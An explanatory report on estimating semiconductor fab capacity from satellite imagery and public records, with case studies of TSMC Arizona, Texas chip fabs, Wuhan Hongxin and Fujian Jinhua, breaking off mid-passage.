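# Satellite imagery and open-source monitoring of semiconductor fabs

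## What a fab looks like from outside and which records describe it

Open-source monitoring of semiconductor fabs (fabrication plants) uses satellite images and public records to estimate how many silicon wafers a chip factory can process and what kind of chips it makes. Market researchers count fabs to forecast the supply of chips and the demand for equipment. The United States restricts the chipmaking equipment that companies may sell to China, and Chinese chipmakers disclose little about their plants, so governments and policy analysts who want to know what the restrictions achieve have to estimate production from outside. Proposed international limits on chip production would rely on the same methods.

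Fabs are hard to hide because they are large and take years to build. According to Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023), a typical one is 70 feet tall, costs more than $10 billion, and takes 7,000 construction workers three to four years to complete. However, outside observers mostly want to know about the machines, which are hidden under the roof.

### The building and its surroundings

A fab builds chips on a wafer layer by layer, repeating the same cycle of steps many times. *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plant in Phoenix, briefly describes the cycle. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called resist. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light, and an etching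 machine then cuts the pattern into the film. Sometimes a beam of ions then changes how well parts of the pattern conduct. The industry calls each of these machines a tool, and an Intel fab has more than 1,200 of them.

The tools stand in a cleanroom, a space with filtered air, because a stray particle can ruin a chip. Each of Intel's cleanrooms could hold four American football fields, but the cleanroom is only one of the building's four levels. Above it are the fan deck and the interstitial, which supply clean air at a fixed temperature and humidity. Below it is the subfab, with thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets and the pipes that carry gases, liquids and exhaust to and from the tools. The lowest level holds electrical panels, the main utility pipes, chillers and compressors. In a building with this layout, the roof area is a rough upper limit on the cleanroom area, and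 multiplying it by the number of storeys would overstate the cleanroom's size. The building's height doesn't help with the estimate either, because the tallest level is the interstitial. According to Intel's online tour of a fab, the lithography side of the building has a floor of extra-thick concrete and steel to protect the equipment there from vibration. This clue to the interior is visible only during construction.

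Services take up much of the rest of the site. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, lists central utility plants, electrical substations, wastewater treatment, support buildings, offices and logistics facilities. The central utility plant is usually the largest of these and the easiest to recognise. Stantec's *Building 39 Central Utility Plant Building 51X* describes a 58,000-square-foot plant that the engineering firm designed for a research fab. The plant contains chilled and hot water systems, compressed dry air, waste treatment and ultrapure water. A trestle carries pipes from the plant to the fab, including lines for gases that ignite in air. On a site with several large buildings, a trestle like this is good evidence of which utility plant serves which fab.

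Chillers remove the heat that tools and air systems produce, and cooling towers release it outdoors. From above, the towers look like rows of large round fans, often with a plume of vapour in cold weather. Counting them gives only a rough idea of the fab's planned cooling capacity, because designs differ. Intel puts chillers inside the fab, on the bottom level, while Stantec's client has its chilled-water systems in a separate building.

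Water and gas need their own plants. Fabs use ultrapure water to rinse, etch and polish wafers, and polishing has become one of the largest uses, according to *Semiconductor Fab Utilities Overview* by the equipment maker MKS. The used water contains acids, ammonia and fluoride, and TSMC's Phoenix site has a separate treatment system for each. In satellite images, the water plant appears as tanks, basins and pipework. The gas yard supplies very pure nitrogen, argon and other gases, and its tall storage tanks are recognizable by their shadows. In Phoenix, two outside gas companies are building their own plants at the west end of the site, so records about the fab also exist under other companies' names. Corrosive and toxic exhaust passes through scrubbers before it reaches the open air.

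The last large item is the substation. NIST expects each of the three planned Phoenix fabs to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production, or a steady draw of about 119 megawatts. A load that size needs transformers and high-voltage lines that are easy to see in satellite images. However, this equipment is sized for the planned load and looks the same whether the fab draws all of it or a tenth. The three fabs will also share some buildings, water systems and warehouses, so an analyst cannot always assign outdoor equipment to one fab.

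### From shell to output

A fab project can stall at any of several steps between an empty building and a finished wafer. Builders first put up and enclose the shell, which is the fab building without its cleanroom or tools. They then fit it out. *Closing The Loop*, a guide by the construction firm JE Dunn, describes the milestone for this step as the point when the building holds positive air pressure, so that air leaks outwards and dust stays out. Tool move-in follows. Crews connect each tool to power, gas, water and exhaust, and engineers test and tune it before it can work on wafers for sale.

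Reports about fabs often give one figure for "capacity", which can mean at least two things. Planned capacity is the number of wafers a fab will be able to start each month once it has all its tools, and installed capacity is the number it can start with the tools now in place. Both are usually given in wafer starts per month. Utilisation is actual wafer starts divided by installed capacity, and it changes with demand, breakdowns and the supply of parts. Output is the number of finished wafers leaving the fab. It lags wafer starts by the processing time and is slightly lower because some wafers are scrapped along the way.

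Suppose a company announces a fab for 50,000 wafer starts per month. Two years later it has tools for 30,000 and runs them at 80% utilisation, so it starts 24,000 wafers a month. If a third of those are for its most advanced process node (a generation of chipmaking technology, such as "7 nm", with smaller numbers for denser chips), it starts 8,000 advanced wafers a month. Even though the company didn't lie, the announced number is about six times too high for someone tracking advanced chips.

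NIST considered a half-equipped fab of this kind in an assessment that compared TSMC's full plan with a case in which the company received no federal money and bought no more tools after April 2024. In that case, the first fab would run at 50–70% of the capacity it would otherwise reach, and the second would remain a weathertight shell, 20% complete, with no tools. Satellite images would show the second fab's condition well enough, but the first would look almost exactly like a fully equipped fab.

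Counting tools would not show installed capacity either. Each wafer has to pass through every kind of tool in its sequence, many of them repeatedly, so the scarcest kind limits the output of the whole line. A fab with most of its 1,200 tools but too few lithography machines has far less capacity than the tool count implies. Capacity also depends on the mix of products. Denser chips generally need more steps per wafer, so the same tools can process fewer wafers.

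| Link in the chain | What an outsider can see | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | The building itself, at every stage | Building permits, construction tenders |
| Cleanroom | An upper limit on its area, from the roof | Occupancy approvals, environmental filings, contractors' statements |
| Installed tools | Deliveries, at best | Tool tenders, suppliers' statements, company filings |
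| Installed capacity | Nothing directly | Company filings, commercial databases |
| Utilisation | Weak signs such as heat, vapour and traffic | Utility data, company filings |
| Output | Nothing directly | Company filings |
| Share of output at each node | Nothing | Company filings, tool tenders, job postings |

### What satellites measure

Three types of commercial satellite sensor are useful for watching fabs. Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Vantor, formerly part of Maxar, operates ten of them and advertises images at 30 cm resolution and up to 15 passes a day over the same place. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a university reference page, lists the six newest at 34 cm in black and white when the satellite looks straight down, and 1.36 m in colour. Planet, another American operator, offers wider coverage in less detail. Its *Our Constellations*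 lists near-daily images at 3 m, and images at 50 cm on request, up to several times a day. NASA, which has acquired some of Planet's imagery, gives the same resolutions.

Satellite images at 30 cm resolution show far more detail of a fab than images at 3 m. Intel's fabs cover at least 250,000 square feet, or about 23,000 square metres. A roof of that size fills some 2,600 pixels at 3 m, enough to follow earthworks, steel and roofing from week to week, and about 260,000 at 30 cm. A cooling-tower fan six metres across is only two pixels wide at 3 m, but such fans can be counted at 30 cm. Planet is preparing a satellite fleet that would provide near-daily coverage at about 1 m.

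Frequent satellite passes matter less than operators' advertising suggests. Tracking a building that takes three years to finish does not require 15 images a day, and cloud and darkness spoil many of them. An archive of past images is more useful, because an analyst who first hears of a site in 2026 can go back and find the month when the ground was still bare. Frequent passes do help with brief events such as tool deliveries, though an image of a crate on a loading dock shows little about the machine inside.

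Radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud and rain because they send out microwaves and record the echo (Alaska Satellite Facility, *SAR*). Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines a series of echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves along its orbit, which makes the image as sharp as one from a very long antenna. Without this technique, 10 m resolution from orbit at a wavelength of about 5 cm would require an antenna some 4,250 m long, too long for any satellite to carry (NASA, *What is SAR*). Buildings appear as bright spots because their walls and corners reflect the signal straight back to the satellite (Alaska Satellite Facility, *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar*). The Finnish operator ICEYE (2025) sells radar images with a resolution as fine as 16 cm. At a cloudy site, radar images can help an analyst date the arrival of a steel frame or a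 row of tanks. They don't record colour or temperature and, like photographs, don't show what is under the roof.

Only thermal satellites, which measure heat, can plausibly show whether a plant is running. The British company SatVu released the first images from its HotSat-2 satellite in May 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the company recorded heat from a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. It also describes an Australian gas plant as running at 50% of capacity, but doesn't explain how SatVu reached that figure. SatVu calls thermal data the only kind that gives a definitive answer about utilisation.

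That claim goes too far for fabs. SatVu's first examples were all energy sites, and a refinery goes from cold to hot when it restarts. A fab's air systems have to hold the cleanroom at the right temperature and humidity however many wafers the tools are processing. Warm cooling towers are therefore decent evidence that the building is switched on, but much poorer evidence of whether it runs at 60% or 90% of capacity. Resolution is another limit. HotSat-1, the predecessor, produced thermal images at 3.5 m before it failed after six months, according to SpaceNews' *SatVu to expand thermal imaging constellation with NATO-backed funds*. At that resolution, an analyst can tell a warm utility plant from a cold one but can hardly separate one cooling fan from the next. The record is also short. SatVu plans ten satellites and up to 20 passes a day, as Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as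 the Missing EO Layer* reports. A long series of night images of one fab would be more useful than any single picture because the analyst could compare the fab with itself over time.

None of the three sensors can show what is under the roof. Analysts use documents to learn about the number and type of tools, the pumps beneath them and the wafers being processed.

### What the public records contain

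Construction and environmental permits name the structures on a site and help to date them. TSMC's Phoenix plant needs more than 600 permits, ranging from the structural shell to hazardous materials. Environmental filings (impact assessments and permit applications) give the expected use of water, power and chemicals. Utility data, where a supplier or regulator publishes them, record how much electricity or water a site actually used. Tenders, the notices in which a buyer invites bids or names the winner, can list tools by type and number. Company filings such as annual reports and share prospectuses cover investment, and sometimes capacity and utilisation. Suppliers of tools, gases and construction work report on their contracts and sales by region. Job postings show when and where a fab is hiring, and often which process or tool applicants should know.

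Most of these documents describe planned operations. The resource figures in NIST's assessment assume full production and are based on observations at a TSMC fab in Tainan, Taiwan, whose design the Phoenix plant copies as closely as it can. They are a good guide to planned capacity but contain almost nothing about utilisation. They can also change when nothing at the site has changed. Within a week of the draft assessment's publication, TSMC raised its estimate of the site's total water demand from 14.6 to 17.3 million gallons a day, an increase of 18%. Some projects may have no such assessment because, as NIST notes, a US law called the Building CHIPS in America Act exempts federal funding decisions for certain chip projects from federal environmental review. Local permits can fill part of the gap. The county issued the Phoenix plant's air permit, and the city issued its wastewater permit.

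Many analysts start from a commercial database instead of collecting the data themselves. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) covers more than 1,600 fabs, with fields for cleanroom area, process node, monthly capacity, construction status and the probability that a planned fab will go ahead. SEMI compiles it from industry sources, public filings, spending plans and investor presentations, and fills the gaps with its own estimates. A capacity figure that matches a company's filing may have come from that filing, so the match doesn't necessarily confirm the figure.

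The OECD's *The chip landscape* compares SEMI's World Fab Watch with databases from the research firm TechInsights and with what chipmakers publish, and finds sizeable differences. Samsung's website listed eleven process nodes for the chips Samsung makes for other companies. World Fab Watch listed five, two of which were not on the website. World Fab Watch records a single node per fab, often the densest one the fab can make, while TechInsights gives a range with rough shares. A plant listed as a 40 nm fab in one may therefore be listed in the other as making 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm chips. Anyone who adds up capacity by node from single entries will tend to assign too many wafers to the smallest nodes.

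For China, databases may instead understate capacity. The OECD considers Chinese data the hardest to obtain because companies there have little reason to be open about capacity or utilisation, and it describes cases in which databases added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them. It concludes that China's real wafer capacity is probably higher than the OECD's estimate. The two biases do not simply cancel out, because a database could list too little capacity in China overall and still assign too much of it to the most advanced node of a particular fab.

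### Why the process node and the owner matter

US export controls on chipmaking tools depend on what a fab makes and who owns it, so an analyst who has only measured a building cannot tell which rules apply to it. Section 744.23 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a supplier to get a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it knows that the item will go to certain uses, among them the production of "advanced-node" chips. A neighbouring fab that makes only older chips can fall outside that rule. The definition of "advanced-node" can also change, as it did in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) revised it for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may export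 controlled goods without a licence, and it covers a listed company's older fabs as well as its newest. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published an Affiliates Rule that would extend the list automatically to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension runs through 10 January 2027. Until then the list covers only the named organisations and units that are not legally distinct from them, such as branches, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A separately incorporated subsidiary is therefore outside the list unless the Bureau adds its name, although Section 744.23 still applies to it. The newest chip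 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals mainly with chips and data centres. Congress may soon tighten tool controls through the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to adopt US standards within 150 days. On 5 December 2026 it was still a bill, and its backers were trying to attach it to the annual defence act, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

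## TSMC in Arizona: following construction from bare ground to production

TSMC's site in north Phoenix is a good place to test what satellite images can predict, because the company has announced dates for most stages of construction. An analyst can compare those dates with archived images to work out how long each stage takes. The campus covers more than 1,100 acres, or about 4.5 square kilometres. TSMC says its current plans include six fabs, two plants that package finished chips, and a research centre. A further $100 billion announced in July 2026 brought the promised investment to $265 billion and the number of fabs and packaging plants to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

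### The dates for five fabs

Work on the first fab began in about 2021, judging by *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), which referred in July 2026 to five years of construction. *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* (Shilov, 2022) reported that builders finished the structure during 2022 and that TSMC began installing tools that December. Volume production followed in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to remarks by TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted by the chip-industry website SemiWiki.

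The start of construction on the second fab is less precisely dated, but NIST's 2024 assessment already treated the building as a partly finished shell. Wei announced on 17 July 2025 that construction was complete, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025). EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose sources expected tools to arrive between July and September 2026. By July 2026, Chen put their arrival a quarter later. TSMC is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027.

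TSMC broke ground on the third fab at the end of April 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. Wei said in January 2026 that the company was applying for permits for the fourth fab. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported that TSMC had confirmed the first construction work on it by late April. The permit applications therefore came about three months before anything was visible on the ground.

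President Trump attended the fifth fab's groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026, *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix*). TSMC gave no production date for the fab, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Trump put the company's Arizona investment at $365 billion during the ceremony, but TSMC later told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

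| Fab | Groundbreaking | Structure complete | Tool move-in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 2021 | 2022 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | By early 2024 | By July 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | April 2025 | No date found | September 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (planned) |
| Fourth | By April 2026 | No date found | No date found | No date found |
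| Fifth | 4 December 2026 | No date found | No date found | None announced |

Most of these dates are accurate only to a quarter, a half-year or a year, so the intervals between them are ranges. The next table gives the shortest and longest intervals that fit the dates.

| Interval | First fab | Second fab, partly planned |
|---|---|---|
| Structure complete to tool move-in | Under 12 months | 14 to 24 months |
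| Tool move-in to volume production | 22 to 25 months | 6 to 15 months |
| Structure complete to volume production | 22 to 36 months | 23 to 36 months |

The whole process took about three and a half years at the first fab. The second fab has waited longer for its tools, but TSMC expects to start production sooner after they arrive. These differences roughly cancel out, so the time from finished structure to volume production is two or three years for both fabs. This is too little evidence for a general rule, since only the first fab has reached volume production and the second could still be delayed.

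Two other published figures cover different periods. EMSNow repeats Nikkei's estimate that, once the tools are in place, a chipmaker can need up to a year to qualify its production lines and increase output, and longer for advanced chips, which take more than 1,000 steps. The first fab's 22 to 25 months start earlier, at the ceremony for its first tools, before most of the installation work. Wei's figure of five to seven years, from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), includes developing the chip technology, which can begin long before anyone clears a site.

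### What each stage looks like from above

Grading is the easiest stage to put a date on, because bare soil stands out against desert scrub even at 3 m resolution. It also reveals the least about the building, which could still be a warehouse. Foundations reveal more, but each layer hides the one before as crews dig pits for the footings, lay grids of steel reinforcing bars and pour concrete over them. The extra-thick slab that protects a fab's tools from vibration may be exposed for just a few weeks, and only the sharpest satellite images or a drone can capture it.

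The steel frame comes next. Cranes and long shadows reveal it in photographs. Once the roof is on, the outside changes much less, although a year or more of interior work may remain.

Once the roof closes, the best evidence of progress is in the yard outside. Cooling towers, gas tanks, transformers and pipe racks have to be ready before engineers can run the tools, so their arrival shows that the owner is still spending money. A yard that is still empty a year after the roof closes suggests a pause. An empty yard is weaker evidence of a pause at the later Phoenix fabs, which can use some of the equipment built for earlier ones.

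Tool deliveries are the hardest stage to see. TSMC publicised them for its first fab and named six suppliers whose tools it was installing, including ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Without that announcement, the trucks would have looked much like those bringing building supplies.

### How far ahead an image lets an analyst forecast

The most useful forecast starts from a finished structure. An analyst who saw the second fab's completed building in July 2025, and knew only how long the first fab had taken, would add 22 to 36 months and predict volume production between May 2027 and July 2028. That window includes TSMC's current target, but it also includes the first half of 2028, and the company planned on 2028 until January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The analyst could not have determined from an image of the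 building which schedule TSMC would follow. The structure was already complete while the company was working to bring production forward by several quarters, so most of the time it hoped to save had to come from work inside the building.

Images are better at ruling out dates that are too early. Shilov reported that in December 2022 TSMC planned to start making 3 nm chips in Phoenix by 2026. The structure of the second fab was still unfinished at the end of 2024. Even if that fab had matched the shortest interval in the first fab's record, 22 months, volume production could not have begun before the last weeks of 2026. A recent image of the site could therefore have shown that the original target was at serious risk.

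Forecasts from bare ground are much less precise. TSMC plans to move tools into the third fab 28 or 29 months after groundbreaking. If the fifth fab follows the same schedule, its tools will arrive in the spring of 2029. Adding the shortest and longest times between tool move-in and volume production (6 and 25 months) puts the start of production between October 2029 and June 2031. This window of about 20 months assumes that TSMC builds without a pause, which it hasn't promised. In July, when a UBS analyst asked about the timetable for the Arizona investment, Wei said it would depend on the market.

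Tool move-in distinguishes a fab that is on its way to production from a finished building that might stay empty, as Samsung's building in Taylor, Texas, did for a time. Knowing the move-in date does little to narrow the timing of production, since 6 to 25 months is still a wide range.

None of these forecasts is about the number of wafers. TSMC says only that the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers per month. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports a plan for at least 100,000 wafer starts per month across the site, with no date. If that figure covers the six fabs in the current plan, the average is at least about 17,000 per fab, but it isn't known how evenly TSMC will divide the total. The reported output is in chips. According to GeekRadar, Apple says the Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026,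 but converting that to wafers would require knowing the size of each chip and the share that work.

Counting buildings is not enough to determine TSMC's wafer capacity. Wei's "four or more" additional fabs include packaging plants, which process finished wafers from other fabs and so add no wafer starts. In Taiwan, TSMC is converting tools from 5 nm to 3 nm production, which raises its 3 nm capacity without a new building.

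### A Chinese broker checks American sites

In August 2026 a Chinese broker used satellite images to check the progress of TSMC's Phoenix site and of several fabs that the American memory maker Micron is building. The images came from Jilin-1, a group of satellites run by Changguang Satellite, a Chinese company that the United States has sanctioned for allegedly helping Iran. A company spokesman described Jilin-1 images as publicly available, according to *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026).

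The findings are known from a summary that CFi.CN published on 18 August, *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026). Its headline translates in part as "satellite remote sensing confirms acceleration in semiconductor capital spending". According to the summary, work on the main structure of Micron's Idaho fab was progressing steadily. In New York, Micron had poured its first concrete and begun the main structure. Its plants in Singapore and Japan were growing above ground. In Phoenix, workers were closing the roofs of some buildings and still preparing the ground elsewhere. The broker concluded that progress on Micron's projects broadly matched the company's official reports.

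This is useful evidence that the companies were not inventing their construction progress. For New York, an outsider can also compare the images with Micron's permit filings, which contain far more about the planned fab. But CFi.CN doesn't name the broker, date the images or print them, so a reader cannot repeat the comparison. It also doesn't explain how long a delay the broker would have counted as a mismatch, and a building that was three months late might look much the same as one that was on time.

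The note's main argument was that overseas fab projects were moving from groundwork and structures to cleanrooms, electrical systems and other building services. The images could not fully support this either, because that work happens largely indoors. Jilin-1 could show that some buildings were nearly ready for it, but the broker had to infer the rest from the usual order of construction and from company schedules. The images also could not confirm the headline's claim about capital spending, because they don't show tool orders.

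The broker had an incentive to predict a boom in cleanroom work, because brokers earn money when their research persuades clients to trade. It recommended two Chinese cleanroom contractors with Taiwanese backgrounds, Yaxiang Jicheng and Shenghui Jicheng, as likely to benefit, and pointed investors to a third, Baicheng. CFi.CN doesn't say whether the broker held shares in any of them, but what the broker chose to emphasise deserves more suspicion than its description of concrete and roofs.

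### Drone footage of the Texas chip fabs

Drones fly low enough to record details that satellites miss. In Texas, the flight instructor Joe Tegtmeyer has used one to film two sites where Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building chip factories. The smaller is the Advanced Technology Chip Fab, a development plant beside Tesla's car factory in Austin. The larger, Terafab, is about 100 miles east in Grimes County.

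Musk announced the Austin fab on 21 March 2026, and builders broke ground in April, according to Basenor's *Giga Texas Chip Fab Foundation and Megapack Expansion Push Forward* (2026). Footage from late July shows crews strengthening the soil with piers, spreading gravel and extending the foundation south. Tom's Hardware's *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk's new ATCF chip fab* (2026) also quotes Tegtmeyer on four new permits for a trailer complex to house contractors. By 14 September, workers had laid yellow moisture barriers and reinforcing bars over a large part of the foundation, ready for concrete.

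These images date the groundwork to within a few days, which is more precise than most of TSMC's announcements. The commentary around them is less reliable. Basenor, which sells accessories for Tesla cars, described crews laying the foundation on 7 August, but its *Tesla & SpaceX Chip Fab at Giga Texas* (2026) announced on 10 September that foundation work had "officially kicked off", and called the Austin site Terafab. It also treated the dense reinforcement as proof of a cleanroom building. The reinforcement is consistent with one, but Basenor already knew what the companies said they were building. An analyst looking at an unlabelled site would also have to consider other heavy industrial buildings.

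Basenor expects the Austin fab to begin operating in 2028 or 2029. If it took about three and a half years, as the first Phoenix fab did, volume production would begin in late 2029. A small development plant might make its first wafers sooner, and it might not be intended for volume production. The project is still at the foundation stage, so the footage cannot show which outcome is more likely.

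At Terafab, the drone flights helped establish when construction began. In late July, Tom's Hardware was still waiting for evidence that the project had moved beyond preparation. Two months later, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) described new footage of concrete supports on a large rectangular section of the foundation, with reinforcing bars ready beside it. The supports had appeared since a flight on 11 September, and crews had cleared more trees. All these reports rely on Tegtmeyer's footage, so they don't independently confirm one another.

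Terafab's capacity is known only from announcements. Its headline target is one terawatt a year, which presumably refers to the electrical power used by the computers its chips would run. Converting that target into wafer starts would require many assumptions about the chips. Cost estimates also vary. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) puts the cost at $16.8 billion, while Tom's Hardware cites a filing for a $55 billion facility that could grow to $119 billion. Some of the difference may come from counting different phases. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) notes that Musk has no background in chip production and has a history of overpromising on goals and timelines.

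Even a measured floor area would be hard to convert into a number of wafers. Musk wants to make processors and memory and package them "all under one roof", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*. Nobody outside the companies knows how they will divide the space, so an analyst cannot use the ratio of floor area to wafers from a fab that makes only processors.

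Satellite images could soon settle how large the building is. Stimson (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*, puts it at 100 million square feet, or about 9.3 million square metres. Jin puts the main complex at more than 900,000 square metres, roughly a tenth as much. On a single level, a building of the larger size would cover a square about 3 km on each side, and one of the smaller size a square just under 1 km on each side. Even satellite images with 3 m resolution are sharp enough to distinguish the two once the foundations are laid out. If the outline matches the smaller figure, the larger one could be right only if the building had about ten floors of that size.

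## Factories that stood without making chips: Wuhan Hongxin, Fujian Jinhua and Samsung's Taylor plant

The forecasts for Phoenix assumed that tools would be installed soon after the building went up. At three other sites they weren't, or came years late. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) ran out of money while its fab was still under construction. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, had begun trial production when US export controls cut it off from its suppliers. Samsung built a fab in Taylor, Texas, but waited for customers before equipping it. Estimates of wafer output based on these buildings would have been far too high.

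### Wuhan Hongxin: the money failed before the tools came

A district government in Wuhan and a private company from Beijing founded HSMC in November 2017. They announced an investment of 128 billion yuan, or almost $20 billion, and HSMC promised on its website to make 30,000 wafers a month at 14 nm. *No experience, no technology, no talent*, an investigation by the student newspaper The Young Reporter, reports that HSMC also planned a 7 nm line of the same capacity. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductors* (2021), builders broke ground in early 2018, and more than 2,000 workers came to the site every day before the pandemic.

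The first phase consisted of a production building and a research building totalling more than 390,000 square metres, according to the district government. TechNode (2020) put the planned structure at 650,000 square metres, and The Young Reporter gives 220,000 for the site. These figures probably measure different things, and an archived satellite image could at least settle the footprint. HSMC planned to install 1,200 sets of equipment in the fab, but the only major tool known to have arrived was one ASML lithography machine.

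Signs of progress and signs of trouble overlapped for about a year.

| Period | Signs of progress | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2019 | Full car parks and crowded streets around the site | A court freezes 220,000 square metres of land after a builder complains of unpaid bills |
| December 2019 | HSMC celebrates the arrival of the ASML machine | Construction stops |
| January 2020 | HSMC still pays its own staff in full | HSMC mortgages the machine; unpaid building workers storm the district government's offices |
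| May and June 2020 | HSMC is still hiring engineers and employs more than 400 people | A recruit complains online of a postponed start date; the chief executive resigns |
| July to September 2020 | Dozens of vehicles are still parked outside | The district admits a shortfall of 112 billion yuan; the cleanroom contractor reports that it has stopped work |

The earliest warning came from the court record, where an order freezing land for HSMC's second phase revealed that builders were going unpaid. The Young Reporter dates the order to 12 September 2019, while Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That’s Left* (2021) puts it in November. On either date, it was in force before HSMC held its ceremony for the ASML machine on 22 December. Because the frozen land was for the second phase, the order did not itself stop work on the first fab.

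The machine was the most misleading sign of progress. The Wuhan authorities called it the only one in mainland China capable of making 7 nm chips, but an industry source said that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had about ten (Caixin, *Wuhan’s Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project Isn’t as Special*, 2020). A single machine could not make chips on its own, and within a month HSMC had pledged it to a local bank for about 580 million yuan. The mortgage record described the machine as new and unused, according to *Billion Dollar Heist* (Boyd, 2021), a translation of an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Companies often borrow against equipment, but the word "unused" was good evidence that HSMC had no working production line.

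Activity at the site signalled the project's problems much later than the documents did. South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductor drive stalls in Wuhan, exposing gap in hi-tech production capabilities* reported dozens of vehicles from several provinces outside the gate in 2020, although a gatekeeper said there had been no new construction that year. A series of satellite images could have shown that the steel frames had stopped growing. However, Wuhan was in lockdown from late January to early April, so for several months an analyst could reasonably have attributed motionless cranes to the lockdown.

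Missing utility equipment might have been a better clue. The same reporter described cranes, dormitories and steel frames but did not mention cooling towers, gas tanks or a substation. A fab that was supposed to be moving beyond its first phase by the end of 2019 should have had them by then. This is only suggestive, since the reporter may not have thought such equipment worth mentioning.

L&K Engineering, the cleanroom contractor, provided the most specific evidence when it disclosed in its half-year report that it had halted work over late payments. But L&K published the report more than six months after construction had stopped, so the disclosure confirmed the failure but gave no early warning of it.

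HSMC had received 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Gan in *Out of bargaining chips*. That was about 12% of the planned investment of 128 billion yuan. After the collapse, Peng wrote in *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that the full 128 billion had vanished, mistaking the planned investment for money lost.

Other explanations emerged only in January 2021, when 36Kr published its investigation. It described an uneven factory floor, too little emergency power and a ceiling too low for the lithography machine. One of the founders had used a false name, and the main contractor had never built a fab. (Boyd writes that HSMC copied an old TSMC factory and Gan that it copied an old SMIC one, although both draw on 36Kr.) Satellite images would not have shown these defects, but an analyst could have looked up the contractor's previous projects at the time, and by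 2020 corporate records showed that HSMC's majority owner had not paid in the 1.8 billion yuan it had promised.

Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) never made a chip. It told its remaining staff in February 2021 that it had no plans to resume work. Caixin's reporters found three unfinished buildings and a few idle cranes.

### Fujian Jinhua: a fab that lost its suppliers

Jinhua got much further. It was founded in February 2016 in Jinjiang, on China's south-east coast, and planned to make 60,000 DRAM wafers a month. Trial production began in 2018 as the $5.65 billion fab neared completion, the South China Morning Post reported. By that autumn Jinhua had about 1,000 staff, a main fab of 274,000 square metres and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). The pilot line's output was about 8% of the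 monthly output Jinhua had planned.

The US government put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018 and said that it would normally refuse licences. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gives as one reason for the listing that Jinhua was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity". The fab's progress was therefore part of the reason for the measure that stopped it, although forecasters usually grow more confident as a fab nears completion.

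Engineers from the American toolmaker Applied Materials packed up the same day. Two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers, and ASML's staff left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing the memory technology with Jinhua, suspended its part of the development on 31 October.

Little of this was visible from outside. In November, trucks were still delivering chemicals, builders were refitting the interior, and Jinhua's recruiters were touring colleges. The site had its power plants, so an analyst looking for missing utility equipment would have found nothing wrong. The only outdoor clue was that Bloomberg found no bulldozers on the plot for the second fab, and it was a weak one because an outsider would not have known when work there was due to start.

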